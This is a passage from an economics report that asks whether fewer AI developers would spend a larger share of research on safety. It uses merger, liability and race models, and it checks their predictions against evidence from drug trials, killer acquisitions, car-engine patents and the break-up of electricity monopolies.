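With two owners of two laboratories each, the share would be 34.9 per cent. Going from four owners to two adds only 2.4 percentage points, while going from two to one adds 5. As long as there are two companies, when one cuts its capabilities spending, the other raises its own and offsets part of the cut.

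The first merger also lowers the merging companies' combined profit by about 0.1 per cent, because their rivals take advantage when they spend less on capabilities. Moraga-González and colleagues find that mergers in their basic model tend to be unprofitable for this reason. Companies would need another reason to merge, such as sharing the cost of developing an AI model.

### Changing the assumptions

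The table solves the same example under different assumptions. In the last row, an owner closes every laboratory it buys and keeps the savings.

| Assumption changed | Four companies | Two of the four merge | One owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 33.3% | 39.9% |
| Safety has a difficulty of 1 | 43.7% | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| The safety prize is $0.5 billion | 5.9% | 8.0% | 23.2% |
| The safety prize is $0.1 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
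| Merged companies close laboratories | 32.5% | 30.9% | 24.7% |

Making safety easier reverses the result. Safety then has the higher ratio of profit to difficulty, so competition overcrowds it and a merger moves money out of it. Nobody has measured either ratio for AI.

The size of the safety prize matters even more. If the prize is below about $420 million, four independent companies do no safety research, while a single owner still does some. Below about $170 million, the single owner does none either. The model's prediction therefore applies only to safety research that customers will pay for.

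A single owner can also devote a much smaller share to safety than is best for society. Suppose the winner keeps half the social value of a capabilities advance and a fifth of the social value of a safety advance. The capabilities advance is then worth $3 billion to society and the safety advance $5 billion, and the best safety share is about 63 per cent. The single owner chooses 39.9 per cent because it counts only its own profit. It would choose the best share if it could collect the full value of both advances.

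Closing laboratories reverses the result in the original example. With less research in total, each project is less crowded, and the remaining laboratories concentrate on the more valuable prize. Lefouili and Madio (2025), in *Mergers and Investments*, review a debate about when mergers reduce research. Giulio Federico and colleagues found that a merged company does less research, assuming that it keeps both laboratories and spends equally on them. Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo replied that it may prefer to put everything into one laboratory if extra spending there remains nearly as productive, in which case the chance of a discovery doesn't fall and may rise. In the raffle model, only the total number of tickets matters, so closing a laboratory makes no difference if its whole budget moves to the other one, but does harm if the budget is lost.

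Budgets may shrink even if the laboratories stay open. In a model by Moraga-González and colleagues where companies choose how much to spend, a merged company that moves towards the less profitable project also spends less in total. If the single owner in the example cut its total research by a sixth, it would do about as much safety research as the four companies did, though safety's share would be higher. If it cut more than that, it would do less safety research than they did.

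The effect on total research is less predictable in a newer model. In *Mergers and R&D Investment* (2026), Moraga-González and Motchenkova show that a merged company's reason to invest in one laboratory depends on whether the other succeeds. If both succeed, their products may take sales from each other, but if only one does, its success makes up for the other's failure. Depending on the market, the company may invest more only if research was scarce before the merger, or only if it was plentiful. Sharing discoveries between laboratories can reduce research, because each has less reason to make its own. This could happen with safety research, since its methods are often easy to share.

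The raffle also assumes that losers have nothing to sell. Moraga-González and colleagues let losers sell a lower-quality product, so a merger can raise prices. In their numerical example, the merger helps customers when the losers' product is much worse than the winner's, but hurts them when the products are nearly equal. A merger could therefore improve the division of research and still leave people who use AI worse off, especially if rival models are close substitutes.

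### Who pays for the damage

The portfolio model treats safety as something to sell, but companies also do safety research to avoid losses. A company that bears more of the damage from accidents and misuse has more reason to prevent them, and Vipra and Korinek suggest that a concentrated market may lead producers to take more account of both.

Suppose that if a company spends *e* million dollars on prevention, the expected damage is 10,000/*e* million dollars. If the company bears a fraction *f* of the damage, it chooses *e* to minimise

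*f* × 10,000/*e* + *e*

A company that bears a fraction *f* of the damage spends *e* = 100√*f* million dollars. It spends $100 million if it bears all the damage and $50 million if it bears a quarter. Quadrupling its share of the damage only doubles its spending, because each extra dollar prevents less damage than the one before.

Fewer companies may also mean fewer models to protect. If four companies each bear a quarter of the damage from their own model, they spend $200 million in total and the expected damage is $800 million. A single owner that kept all four models would spend $400 million. If it replaced them with one model that was no more dangerous than any of the four, it would spend $100 million, half as much as the four companies, and the expected damage would fall to $100 million. However, one model with everyone's customers could easily do more damage than one with a quarter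 of them. Vipra and Korinek warn that if much of the economy relies on the same model, a single fault can spread through all of it.

The argument weakens when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $20 billion causes an accident that does $100 billion of damage, it can pay at most a fifth. Four such companies combined could pay four-fifths, so merging them would double their spending on prevention, from 45 to 89 per cent of what a company that bore all the damage would spend. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the kind that worries safety researchers most, merging would also double the spending, but only from about 4 to 9 per cent of that level.

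Giving an AI provider legal responsibility doesn't necessarily change its behaviour either. In an extension of Tsoy's model, dividing existing liability between a provider and its business customers doesn't affect safety, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most of the harm, but may otherwise lower it by making the business less profitable.

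### Losing different opinions

Even a company that spends generously on safety can back the wrong approach. Suppose each research chief has a 10 per cent chance of believing in an unpopular method, and each one who believes in it spends their whole budget on it. With ten independent chiefs who control equal budgets, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one funds the method. With a single chief who controls the same total budget, the chance is only 10 per cent, even though average spending on the method is the same in both cases.

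Models of mergers give some support to this worry. In *The road not taken*, Letina finds that a merger reduces both the variety of projects and the duplication of research. In Richard Gilbert's model, as Moraga-González and colleagues summarise it, companies can try several routes to the same goal, and mergers usually, but not always, reduce the number of projects.

Ending duplicated research has a very different effect from ending a distinct approach. Suppose three methods of oversight each have an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 49 per cent, and it falls to 36 per cent if a merged company drops one of them. If the company instead closes a team that was repeating another team's experiments exactly, the chance stays at 49 per cent and the money can go to other work. Judging a merger therefore requires knowing which projects ended as well as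 how many.

Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives a reason why even a market with many researchers may have too little variety in its research. A scientist who improves a technology that people use now can sell the result immediately. One who improves a technology that people may need later has to wait, and by then somebody else may have built a better version on that work. The first scientist gets nothing from the better version.

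In his two-period example, a scientist divides one unit of time between the technologies. The future technology replaces the current one in the second period with probability *p*. Others improve on the scientist's work before then with probability *v*, and each improvement raises quality by a fraction *λ*. If the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent, the scientist's best choice satisfies

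√(time on future / time on current) = *p*(1 − *v*) / [1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)]

Society also benefits when others build on the work, so its best choice satisfies

√(time on future / time on current) = *p*[(1 − *v*) + *v*(1 + *λ*)] / [1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*v*(1 + *λ*)]

When *p* and *v* are both 0.8 and *λ* is 0.5, the scientist spends about 2 per cent of their time on the future technology, whereas society would prefer 43 per cent.

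A company that researches how to oversee much more capable AI systems can't sell the result until such systems exist, and by then others may have better methods. Concentration could encourage this research, because a company that expects to remain dominant can expect to make many of the later improvements itself, which gives it more reason to start than a company that fears losing its lead next year.

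But Acemoglu also describes a remedy that works better when many organisations decide. Some researchers will study the future technology even when it isn't profitable, because they have unusual skills or beliefs or like working on things that others ignore. He points out that a profit-seeking employer would want to redirect them, which may be a reason to have universities and independent laboratories. More variety isn't always better, because if too many people choose the future technology, progress on the current one slows. A dominant company could also preserve variety by letting its researchers choose their own projects, but only if its managers were willing to pay for work they don't believe in.

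### Crowding into popular research

Organisations that decide independently don't necessarily spread their research across different fields. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows how competition can push too many researchers into the same field. It starts with two researchers and two problems. A researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability *p*. Two working on the same problem solve it with probability *q*, which is less than 2*p* because they sometimes duplicate each other's work.

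Suppose *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.75, and the problems are worth $10 million and $6 million. If both researchers choose the $10 million problem and share the expected reward, each expects $3.75 million. Switching to the other problem would bring only $3 million, so both stay. Together they produce an expected $7.5 million, but they would produce an expected $8 million if they split up, so a single owner would assign one researcher to each problem.

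If capabilities is the crowded field, this supports the portfolio model's prediction that having fewer owners would move people into safety research. The same crowding could occur within safety research, for example if outside researchers choose interpretability because it is popular and neglect control. A single funder could correct that more easily than hundreds of separate researchers, if it recognised which subject was neglected.

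Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that innovators keep the same fraction of an innovation's social value in every field, so their result doesn't depend on safety having a smaller reward relative to its social value. Patents reward people for solutions, so they wouldn't stop too many people from starting on the same problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani also note that in the portfolio model, a merger reduces the distortion caused by competition for the more profitable project, but not the one caused by the gap between private and social value.

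Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find two distortions that can counteract each other. Companies race towards easy projects of lower value, but they also take on difficult ones if they can keep more of the social value. In AI, companies might rush out a quick improvement to a model's test scores before a rival does, while also pursuing an ambitious system whose profits they expect to keep. Neither distortion favours safety research that is slow and easy to copy. Bryan and Lemus add that patents and prizes may fail to correct the direction of research even when they produce the right amount of it. A good policy would have to consider inventions companies could have made but didn't.

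### Competition among AI's customers

In Tsoy's model, which covers products rather than long-term research, competing travel agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes takes customers from the others, but the industry gains little when customers switch.

Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the amount of safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency aims for a safety level about 53 per cent above the one that would maximise the industry's profit.

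In the model, competition raises safety compared with coordination among the same agencies, but adding more agencies lowers the safety level each one aims for. Each agency earns less when there are more of them, so it gains less from preventing accidents. Under the same assumptions, each of ten agencies would aim for a safety level about a third lower than each of two would.

The AI provider, by contrast, invests more in safety training when it has more customers, because that training benefits every agency. With enough customers, it may invest so much that the agencies stop doing their own safety training.

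Tsoy argues that the number of AI providers should make little difference to safety investment. Agencies that can switch providers can negotiate lower fees, but an extra unit of safety training is worth as much as before. The argument requires some cost of switching, since otherwise the providers would compete away all their profits. Tsoy also seems to overlook how the providers divide the agencies. If two providers split ten agencies equally, each collects fees for its safety training from only five, and so has less reason to invest than a single provider serving all ten. On that reasoning, a merger between providers could raise safety investment even if it also raised fees.

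### Racing to be first

Companies and countries may also neglect safety because they fear losing a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how supporters of racing see the contest to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as the best people at every intellectual task, as a game between two rivals. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

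That example has only two rivals, but a simple extension shows how their number could matter. Suppose each of *n* companies chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution is the probability that its system is safe, and the company's speed is 1 minus its caution. Its chance of finishing first is its share of everybody's speed. It collects the prize only if it finishes first with a safe system. When all the companies are alike, each chooses

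caution = *n* / (2*n* − 1)

In the last column of the table, every company also loses four times the value of the prize if the winner's system is unsafe.

| Number of companies | Caution if disaster only forfeits the prize | Caution if disaster also hurts every company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 56% | 86% |
| 10 | 53% | 85% |

More rivals mean less caution in both columns, but most of the drop comes with the first rival. Fear of disaster makes a bigger difference than the number of rivals, since ten companies that fear it are more cautious than two that have only the prize to lose. A lone company takes no risks because nobody can overtake it, though in reality impatient investors or a need for revenue could still hurry it.

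Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that racing is in anyone's interest. They argue that it increases the danger to the winner as well as the loser, and that being first may not bring the lasting dominance racers hope for. Racing may make sense if the other side is certain to race, but they doubt that it is, and think cooperation or deterrence could change its decision. Their argument is mainly about states. Companies may find it harder to cooperate if competition law restricts agreements between rivals, although a merger would remove the need for an agreement.

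A company can be cautious in a race without doing safety research. It might delay a release for six months and do no research on oversight during that time. Its safety share would stay the same even though its product became safer.

Vipra and Korinek accept that a single responsible developer could be better than a reckless race, because it would give society time to understand the technology and write rules for it. A small number of developers is also easier to monitor. However, they warn that a dominant company could use its buying power to corner the supply of chips and talent and so develop stronger models faster. They recommend keeping the market open to new competitors while holding the leading companies to safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities.

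### Which assumption drives each prediction

| Model or argument | Effect of having fewer deciders | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Moraga-González and colleagues | Safety share rises | Safety earns a prize but has the lower ratio of profit to difficulty, and budgets and laboratories survive |
| Harm-sharing | More prevention for each model | The company has to pay for the damage and can afford to |
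| Letina | Fewer approaches and less duplication | A merged company coordinates its projects |
| Acemoglu | Fewer unusual choices by researchers | Researchers differ and can follow their own judgement |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | People leave crowded fields | The owner counts the cost of crowding |
| Tsoy | Less safety if competing customers coordinate | Safer products win sales from rivals |
| Race model | More caution | Caution costs time, and losers get nothing |
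| Vipra and Korinek | Less pressure to rush, but more money for capabilities | Dominant companies reinvest their profits |

Some of these predictions can be true together. A merger could raise the share of research spending devoted to safety while reducing the amount of safety research and the number of approaches to it.

Both the portfolio and race models suggest that a merger between two of five leading AI developers would have a small effect as long as the laboratories stay open. In the race model, going from five companies to four raises caution only from 56 to 57 per cent. Closing a laboratory could easily have a larger effect. The models predict a much larger change when the last serious rival disappears, and a regulator would then rely on one company's judgement about which safety research to do.

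## Checking the predictions against drug research

Commercial databases and public registers track individual drug projects from early development to the market, whoever owns them. Governments have also changed the rewards for particular drugs several times. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of how profitable a kind of research is from the effect of how many companies decide whether to do it, which is hard to do in AI. There is strong evidence that profit affects the direction of drug research. There is less evidence about concentration, and most of it concerns competing projects.

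### Bigger markets attract more drugs

A good drug creates its own market, so a correlation between sales and research doesn't prove that sales attract research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of America's baby boomers. They identified which age groups use each category of drug, held those patterns fixed, and calculated how changes in population and income would alter each category's potential market. They then looked at which new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved.

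A 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs (2,203 in the sample) and 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market (442 in the sample). Other data suggested that the actual market grows by about 4 per cent when the potential market grows by 1 per cent, which would explain these large responses. The number of new drugs therefore seems to rise roughly in proportion to sales. Allowing for the time it takes to develop a drug, Acemoglu and Linn concluded that research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years in advance.

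The science behind the drugs may respond much less to market size. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) studied Medicare Part D, which gave older Americans prescription drug insurance, and found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the following decade. If AI is similar, customer demand for monitoring tools will lead to more of those tools, but not necessarily to a better understanding of what happens inside a model.

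Vaccines provide another test. Amy Finkelstein studied three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable: a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, Medicare coverage of flu vaccination, and protection for manufacturers against lawsuits over childhood vaccines. Acemoglu reports that clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely. Patents didn't increase, perhaps because the necessary knowledge already existed.

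Vaccine manufacturers' protection against lawsuits complicates the argument that companies do more safety work when they have to pay for harm. A vaccine prevents far more harm than it causes, but its manufacturer can be sued only for the harm the vaccine causes. A company selling AI safety tools could be in the same position if customers sued it whenever a tool missed something.

### Slow projects get less private money

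Some research is unattractive to companies because it takes too long. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. The first took 3 years and tested a treatment for patients whose cancer had spread. The second tested a treatment for patients whose cancer had not spread. It took 18 years because most such patients live for many years, and the researchers had to wait to see who survived longer. A company paid for the first trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the second.

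An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one before trials begin. The table shows how this affects two drugs that would earn the same profit each year. It assumes that the patent starts with the trial, that profits end with the patent, and that the company values each year's profit 10 per cent less than the previous year's.

| | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
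| Years of protected sales | 17 | 2 |
| Value today, in years of profit | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Value today if both drugs had 17 years of protection from first sale | 6.1 | 1.3 |

Starting the protection at the first sale makes the slow drug more than four times as valuable to the company, but the slow drug is still worth only about a fifth as much as the quick one. The remaining gap comes from the company's preference for early profits. Society also prefers earlier benefits, so the company's preference is a distortion only to the extent that it is stronger than society's.

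To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues divided cancer patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, and counted the clinical trials open to each group from 1973 to 2011. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Recurrent cancers, which have poor survival rates, had more than 17,000 trials, while cancer prevention had about 500.

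Early cancers might be harder to treat. Budish and colleagues tested this with blood cancers, for which the FDA often accepts blood counts and similar measures in place of survival. These substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, let researchers finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. Blood cancers had about 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among them, groups with higher survival rates didn't have fewer trials. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

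Privately funded trials also fell off more steeply than publicly funded ones as survival rates rose, which suggests that companies avoid slow projects more than society would want. However, the register lists a sponsor for only about half the trials. All six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long wait to bring treatments to market. They can't tell how much of the distortion comes from patents and how much from impatience. That limits the lesson for AI, where patents may matter much less.

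### Markups on cures and prevention

Acemoglu's health care estimate compares curative technologies, used once somebody is ill, with preventive ones. Using company accounts from 1980 to 2016, he puts the markup at 1.70 (170 per cent of cost) for curative technologies and 0.46 for preventive ones. He estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1.10 and path dependence, δ, at 0.07. His formula for the best technology ratio then gives

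[(1.70/0.46)⁻¹ × (2.70/1.46)]^1.19 ≈ 0.44

The published figure is 0.43, and the difference is due to rounding. Using ten-year instead of five-year periods gives 0.45. The best ratio of curative to preventive technology is therefore less than half the market's. If a fifth of health researchers worked on prevention (an invented starting point), the planner would want that share to be about 35 per cent.

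A second estimate ignores markups and compares the benefits of 71 medical technologies. Preventive technologies produced about 60 per cent more healthy life for each dollar, which gives a best ratio of 0.58 or 0.59. This ratio is closer to 1 than the first estimate's, so it implies a smaller distortion of technology, although Acemoglu calls the distortion even larger. The estimated welfare loss is larger, at 17 to 18 per cent of health care consumption, compared with 5 to 6 per cent in the first estimate.

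The main weakness is that the list of "preventive" companies includes outpatient doctors, dentists and home care services as well as vaccine makers and diagnostic laboratories. A dentist's markup is poor evidence of the profit from inventing a vaccine. The values of σ and δ also come from a different comparison, of how medical articles on 279 diseases responded to the harm each disease did. Some of Acemoglu's alternative calculations give ratios between 0.11 and 0.17. The cancer evidence makes it plausible that the market neglects prevention, but the figure of 0.43 is too unreliable to apply to AI.

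High markups on cures don't necessarily result from concentration either. Acemoglu attributes them partly to weak regulation, employers' health insurance and the rates Medicare pays. A change in insurance rules could redirect research even if the number of companies stayed the same.

### Acquisitions that end competing projects

The drug company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and didn't develop it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) use the title phrase for deals in which a company buys a project to end it.

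"Killer Acquisitions" tracks 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22 per cent of the projects changed hands through an acquisition. Nearly a quarter of those overlapped with the buyer's business, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way.

After an acquisition, projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were 23.4 per cent less likely to show development activity in a given year than projects that didn't. Before the acquisition, the two groups had developed at about the same rate. The drop was concentrated where few other drugs competed and the buyer's own patent had a long time to run, because a new rival would have cost the buyer most there. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

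A buyer may end a drug project for innocent reasons. A company with a similar drug may recognise sooner that the project is likely to fail. *Killing Innovation*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also discusses problems that affect a whole class of drugs. A buyer that had seen one drug injure patients could be right to stop work on a similar one.

These explanations don't easily account for the importance of patents, since an experienced company should recognise a bad drug whether the company's own patent expires in two years or twelve. Overlapping deals also bunched just below the value at which companies had to notify the competition authorities, and projects bought in those deals were especially likely to end. However, companies reported the end of only 14 per cent of the projects, so Cunningham and colleagues had to infer most endings from a lack of activity. The effect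 on society is also unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new projects.

An AI company that buys a rival may similarly want to end work on the rival's competing model. Suppose a merged company spends $900 million on capabilities research and $100 million on safety, then closes a $300 million capabilities project that duplicates its own model. Its safety share rises from 10 to 14 per cent, although it does no more safety research than before. A buyer could also shelve a start-up's safer design that threatened its sales, as happened with Synacthen, and then safety research would shrink too.

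Evidence on mergers in general is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies by Ornaghi (2009) and by Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) as finding that mergers reduce innovation, and one by Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas (2012) as finding that companies innovate more after a multinational buys them. Even if mergers reduce innovation overall, the share going to any one kind of research could rise or fall.

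### More rivals and quicker projects

Having many independent companies can also distort research. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6, where whichever is invented second is worth only half as much. The total value is 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the treatment does. But the treatment is easier to find, so a company that fears losing the race may pursue it instead of the vaccine.

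Which project companies choose can depend on how many of them there are. Suppose the values are in billions of dollars, one company working alone would need an average of ten years to find the vaccine or five to find the treatment, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. In the model, two companies will both work on the vaccine. With three, each expects $3.65 billion if they all work on the vaccine, but one that switches to the treatment expects $3.71 billion. So they won't all stay with the vaccine, even though that would still be best for society.

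Bryan and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for Covid-19, using data on hundreds of companies that started projects in the first half of 2020, mostly before governments offered large subsidies. In the best allocation, 74 per cent more companies would have worked on vaccines and 17 per cent more on new compounds. Only about a tenth of the vaccine gap would have remained if companies had earned the full social value of their inventions. In this case, companies' inability to capture that value mattered much more than the race. The estimates depend on a model of what companies would have done under different rewards.

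Competition can also push companies towards more valuable projects. Le and Sukhatme (2018), in *Reaching for Mediocrity*, note that many new drugs barely improve on existing ones. They cite a finding that 58 per cent of the 431 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2004 were therapeutically similar to drugs already on sale. In their model, insurers and doctors adopt almost any approved drug, so a company earns a fixed bonus for approval, however small the improvement.

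Suppose a risky drug has a 30 per cent chance of being worth $1 billion to society, and a safe one has a 60 per cent chance of being worth $400 million. Society should prefer the risky drug, because its expected value is $300 million, compared with $240 million for the safe one. If approval brings a bonus of $300 million, a single company expects $390 million from the risky drug and $420 million from the safe one, so it chooses the safe one. If a rival is also working on the safe drug, the two companies split the $400 million when both succeed. This lowers the first company's expected return from the safe drug to $348 million, so it switches to the risky one.

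This result assumes that competition doesn't reduce the bonus. It differs from the Covid-19 model's result because rivals make the easy project less profitable, whereas in the Covid-19 model they make it more urgent. Both effects could occur in AI. A crowded market for chatbots may push some companies towards harder problems, including safety problems that customers will pay to solve, while fear of a rival's next release may push others towards whatever they can finish first.

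### Research into a drug's own harms

The closest parallel to AI safety research is research into the harm a company's own drug may do. Before testing a drug on people in the United States, a company must give the FDA data on toxicity and animal studies. It then usually runs three phases of human trials to show that the drug is safe and effective. Companies pay for most trials of the drugs they want to sell, though public agencies pay for some. Cunningham and colleagues cite an average cost of about $27 million a year for a drug in human trials.

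The same drug trial often measures both benefits and harms, so an analyst can't simply divide its cost between the two. Training AI models on human feedback creates a similar problem.

Trials before approval can easily miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one such case. Once 300,000 people have taken the drug, about 30 will have been injured. Since 2007, American law has allowed the FDA to order companies to study serious risks at their own expense after a drug goes on sale, and to fine those that don't comply.

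An order achieves little if the company never finishes the study, but completion rates are easy to misread. Suppose the FDA has ordered 100 studies, and companies have finished 40, are late on 25, and have 35 that aren't due yet. The completion rate is 40 per cent of all the studies, but 62 per cent of those that should be finished by now. A regulator that has just ordered many new studies will look lax by the first measure even if companies meet every deadline. Comparisons should therefore use studies ordered in the same years and count the late ones separately.

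Companies have little reason to do such studies voluntarily. Suppose a study costs $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a harm, which would reduce the company's profit by $500 million. The study's expected cost to the company is $110 million. If the company owned the drug that most patients would switch to, and so kept $300 million of that profit, the expected cost would be $50 million. The study would still not be worth doing for profit alone. Concentration would also remove a rival that might have paid to expose the problem.

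The amount of safety research drug companies do therefore seems to depend more on legal duty than on market structure. More than half of the companies in Cunningham and colleagues' data started only one drug project, and a company that small must show that its drug is safe, just as a large one must. The blood cancer trials also show that research responds strongly to what a regulator will accept as evidence. But the conclusion that legal duty matters more is a judgement based on rules and incentives, since neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Budish and colleagues measured safety spending separately. A direct test would compare voluntary safety studies in markets with few and many competitors.

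The law also affects the amount of safety research more directly than the share. If every drug needs $20 million of safety tests, a company that spends $100 million on the rest of its development has a safety share of 17 per cent, and one that spends $180 million has a share of 10 per cent, though both have done the tests the law requires. If a merger ends one of two such projects, spending on safety tests falls by $20 million.

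### What carries over to AI

The influence of profit is probably the pattern from drug research that applies best to AI. Drug companies develop more of what people will pay for and avoid projects that pay off late, and AI companies have the same incentives. Research on overseeing future AI systems resembles research on cancer prevention, since the benefits come late and may go to others. Public money filled some of the gap in cancer research, and grants could do the same for AI safety.

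The largest difference is that a drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so it has to do safety research to enter the market. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and a company that does less safety research can often release its model sooner. The large amount of safety testing in the concentrated drug industry therefore doesn't show that concentration will produce the same in AI.

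AI models, like drugs, do need research after release. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. If the model then has 100 million conversations a day, it would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time. Because the companies hold the records of such failures, a duty to investigate would also need rules about access to data.

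Lessons about patents apply less well to AI. A drug patent discloses the invention and stops competitors from selling it for a fixed time, while AI companies depend more on secrecy, computing power and getting ahead of rivals. Changing when patent protection begins might therefore encourage slow cancer research but do little for slow AI safety research. A funder could instead commit in advance to buying a safety tool that meets a stated standard, similar to a remedy Bryan and colleagues propose for drugs. They also suggest exempting joint research ventures from competition law, which might help AI companies share the cost of safety methods that any of them could copy.

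But a standard has to measure the right thing. Cancer researchers can check whether patients live longer, and the blood counts they use as a substitute are closely related to survival. AI researchers have no record of catastrophes to check their tests against. Ren and colleagues also found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, so if a regulator or funder rewarded high scores on one of these, companies could qualify by building more capable models.

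## Checking the predictions against energy research

Drug research gives strong evidence that companies follow profit, but little evidence about what happens when a monopoly ends. The electricity industry can provide that evidence, because in the 1990s many governments broke up their electricity monopolies or exposed them to competition. Two other episodes show how companies respond to harm that falls on outsiders. Car makers changed their research when fuel became more expensive, and nuclear operators paid jointly for safety research after an accident at one of their plants.

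### Fuel prices and car engines

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, sorted car patents from 80 countries into "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to patent more of whichever kind they, or other firms, had patented before.

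Acemoglu re-estimated the effect using 3,412 firms in 58 countries from 1986 to 2005. His five-year figures imply that a 10 per cent rise in the fuel price eventually lowers the ratio of dirty to clean technology by about 16 per cent. With ten-year periods the fall is about 11 per cent. (His text describes the effect as a fall in clean patents. That must be a slip, since it contradicts both his own model and the original study.)

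To work out the best ratio, Acemoglu needed a value for the harm. He started from a worldwide cost of $185 for each tonne of carbon dioxide and counted only the 14 per cent that falls on the United States, or about $26. In his model this makes the externality 0.13. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.73 and path dependence of 0.19, the formula used earlier for automation gives

(1 − 0.13)^5.67 ≈ 0.45

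The published figure is 0.44, and the ten-year version is 0.57. The market's ratio of dirty to clean technology is therefore roughly twice what would be best for Americans. Acemoglu estimates the welfare loss at 2 to 3 per cent.

When he counts the damage the same engines do to the whole world, the externality rises to 0.94 and the best ratio falls almost to zero, so a planner would end nearly all research on dirty engines. A government that counted only the harm AI does to its own citizens could similarly choose a much weaker correction than the world needs.

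The figure of 0.44 shouldn't be carried over to AI, though. The exponent is 5.67 for cars and 2.76 for automation, mainly because buyers can easily replace a petrol car with an electric one. A harm of 10 per cent would justify cutting the technology ratio by 45 per cent for cars but only 25 per cent for automation. Nobody can replace an AI model with a monitoring tool, so a closer parallel to cars would be a choice between two kinds of model that do the same job, one of which is easier to control.

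The evidence from cars concerns fuel prices, which include a government tax, and the influence of past research, so it also provides no information about concentration. Acemoglu assumed equal markups for clean and dirty technology because so few firms specialise in clean technology that his estimates of their markups were unstable.

Research moved the other way after the American shale gas boom. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2019), by Acemoglu and three colleagues, including Aghion, reports that green patents fell relative to fossil fuel patents after shale gas became plentiful. Gas replaced coal, which cut emissions at first, but it also made renewable energy harder to sell. The timing alone doesn't prove that gas caused the fall, because solar panels also became much cheaper in those years. The mechanism is still plausible, and something similar could happen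 in AI. A cheap filter that catches most of a model's dangerous answers would reduce harm now, but it might also weaken the case for paying researchers to make the model itself trustworthy.

### What happened when electricity monopolies ended

Until 1990 the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board alone produced and transmitted the electricity in England and Wales. The government split it into four companies and privatised them. Other European countries opened their electricity markets over the following years. Jamasb and Pollitt (2015), in *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D*, report how spending on electricity research in the European Union changed, in 2004 prices.

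| Who paid | 1985 (€ million) | 2004 (€ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies | 3,774 | 1,063 | −72% |
| National governments | 4,692 | 1,916 | −59% |
| European Union | 557 | 425 | −24% |
| Equipment makers | about 7,900 | about 7,900 | about 0 |

The electricity companies, which had been broken up, made the deepest cuts. But governments also cut their own research budgets by more than half, and in Britain, public spending on energy research was already falling by 1980. Some of the companies' cuts might therefore have happened without any reform.

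The American evidence is better because states reformed at different times. Sanyal and Cohen (2009), in *Powering Progress*, studied utilities from 1990 to 2000 and found that research spending fell by 78.6 per cent after states restructured their markets. The cuts sometimes began when a utility merely expected reform. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when states passed the laws.

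GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that utilities cut their research budgets by about a third between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million. Their research managers said they were preparing for competition by saving money wherever they could. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 38 expected to cut further and only 2 expected to spend more.

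### Was it the break-up?

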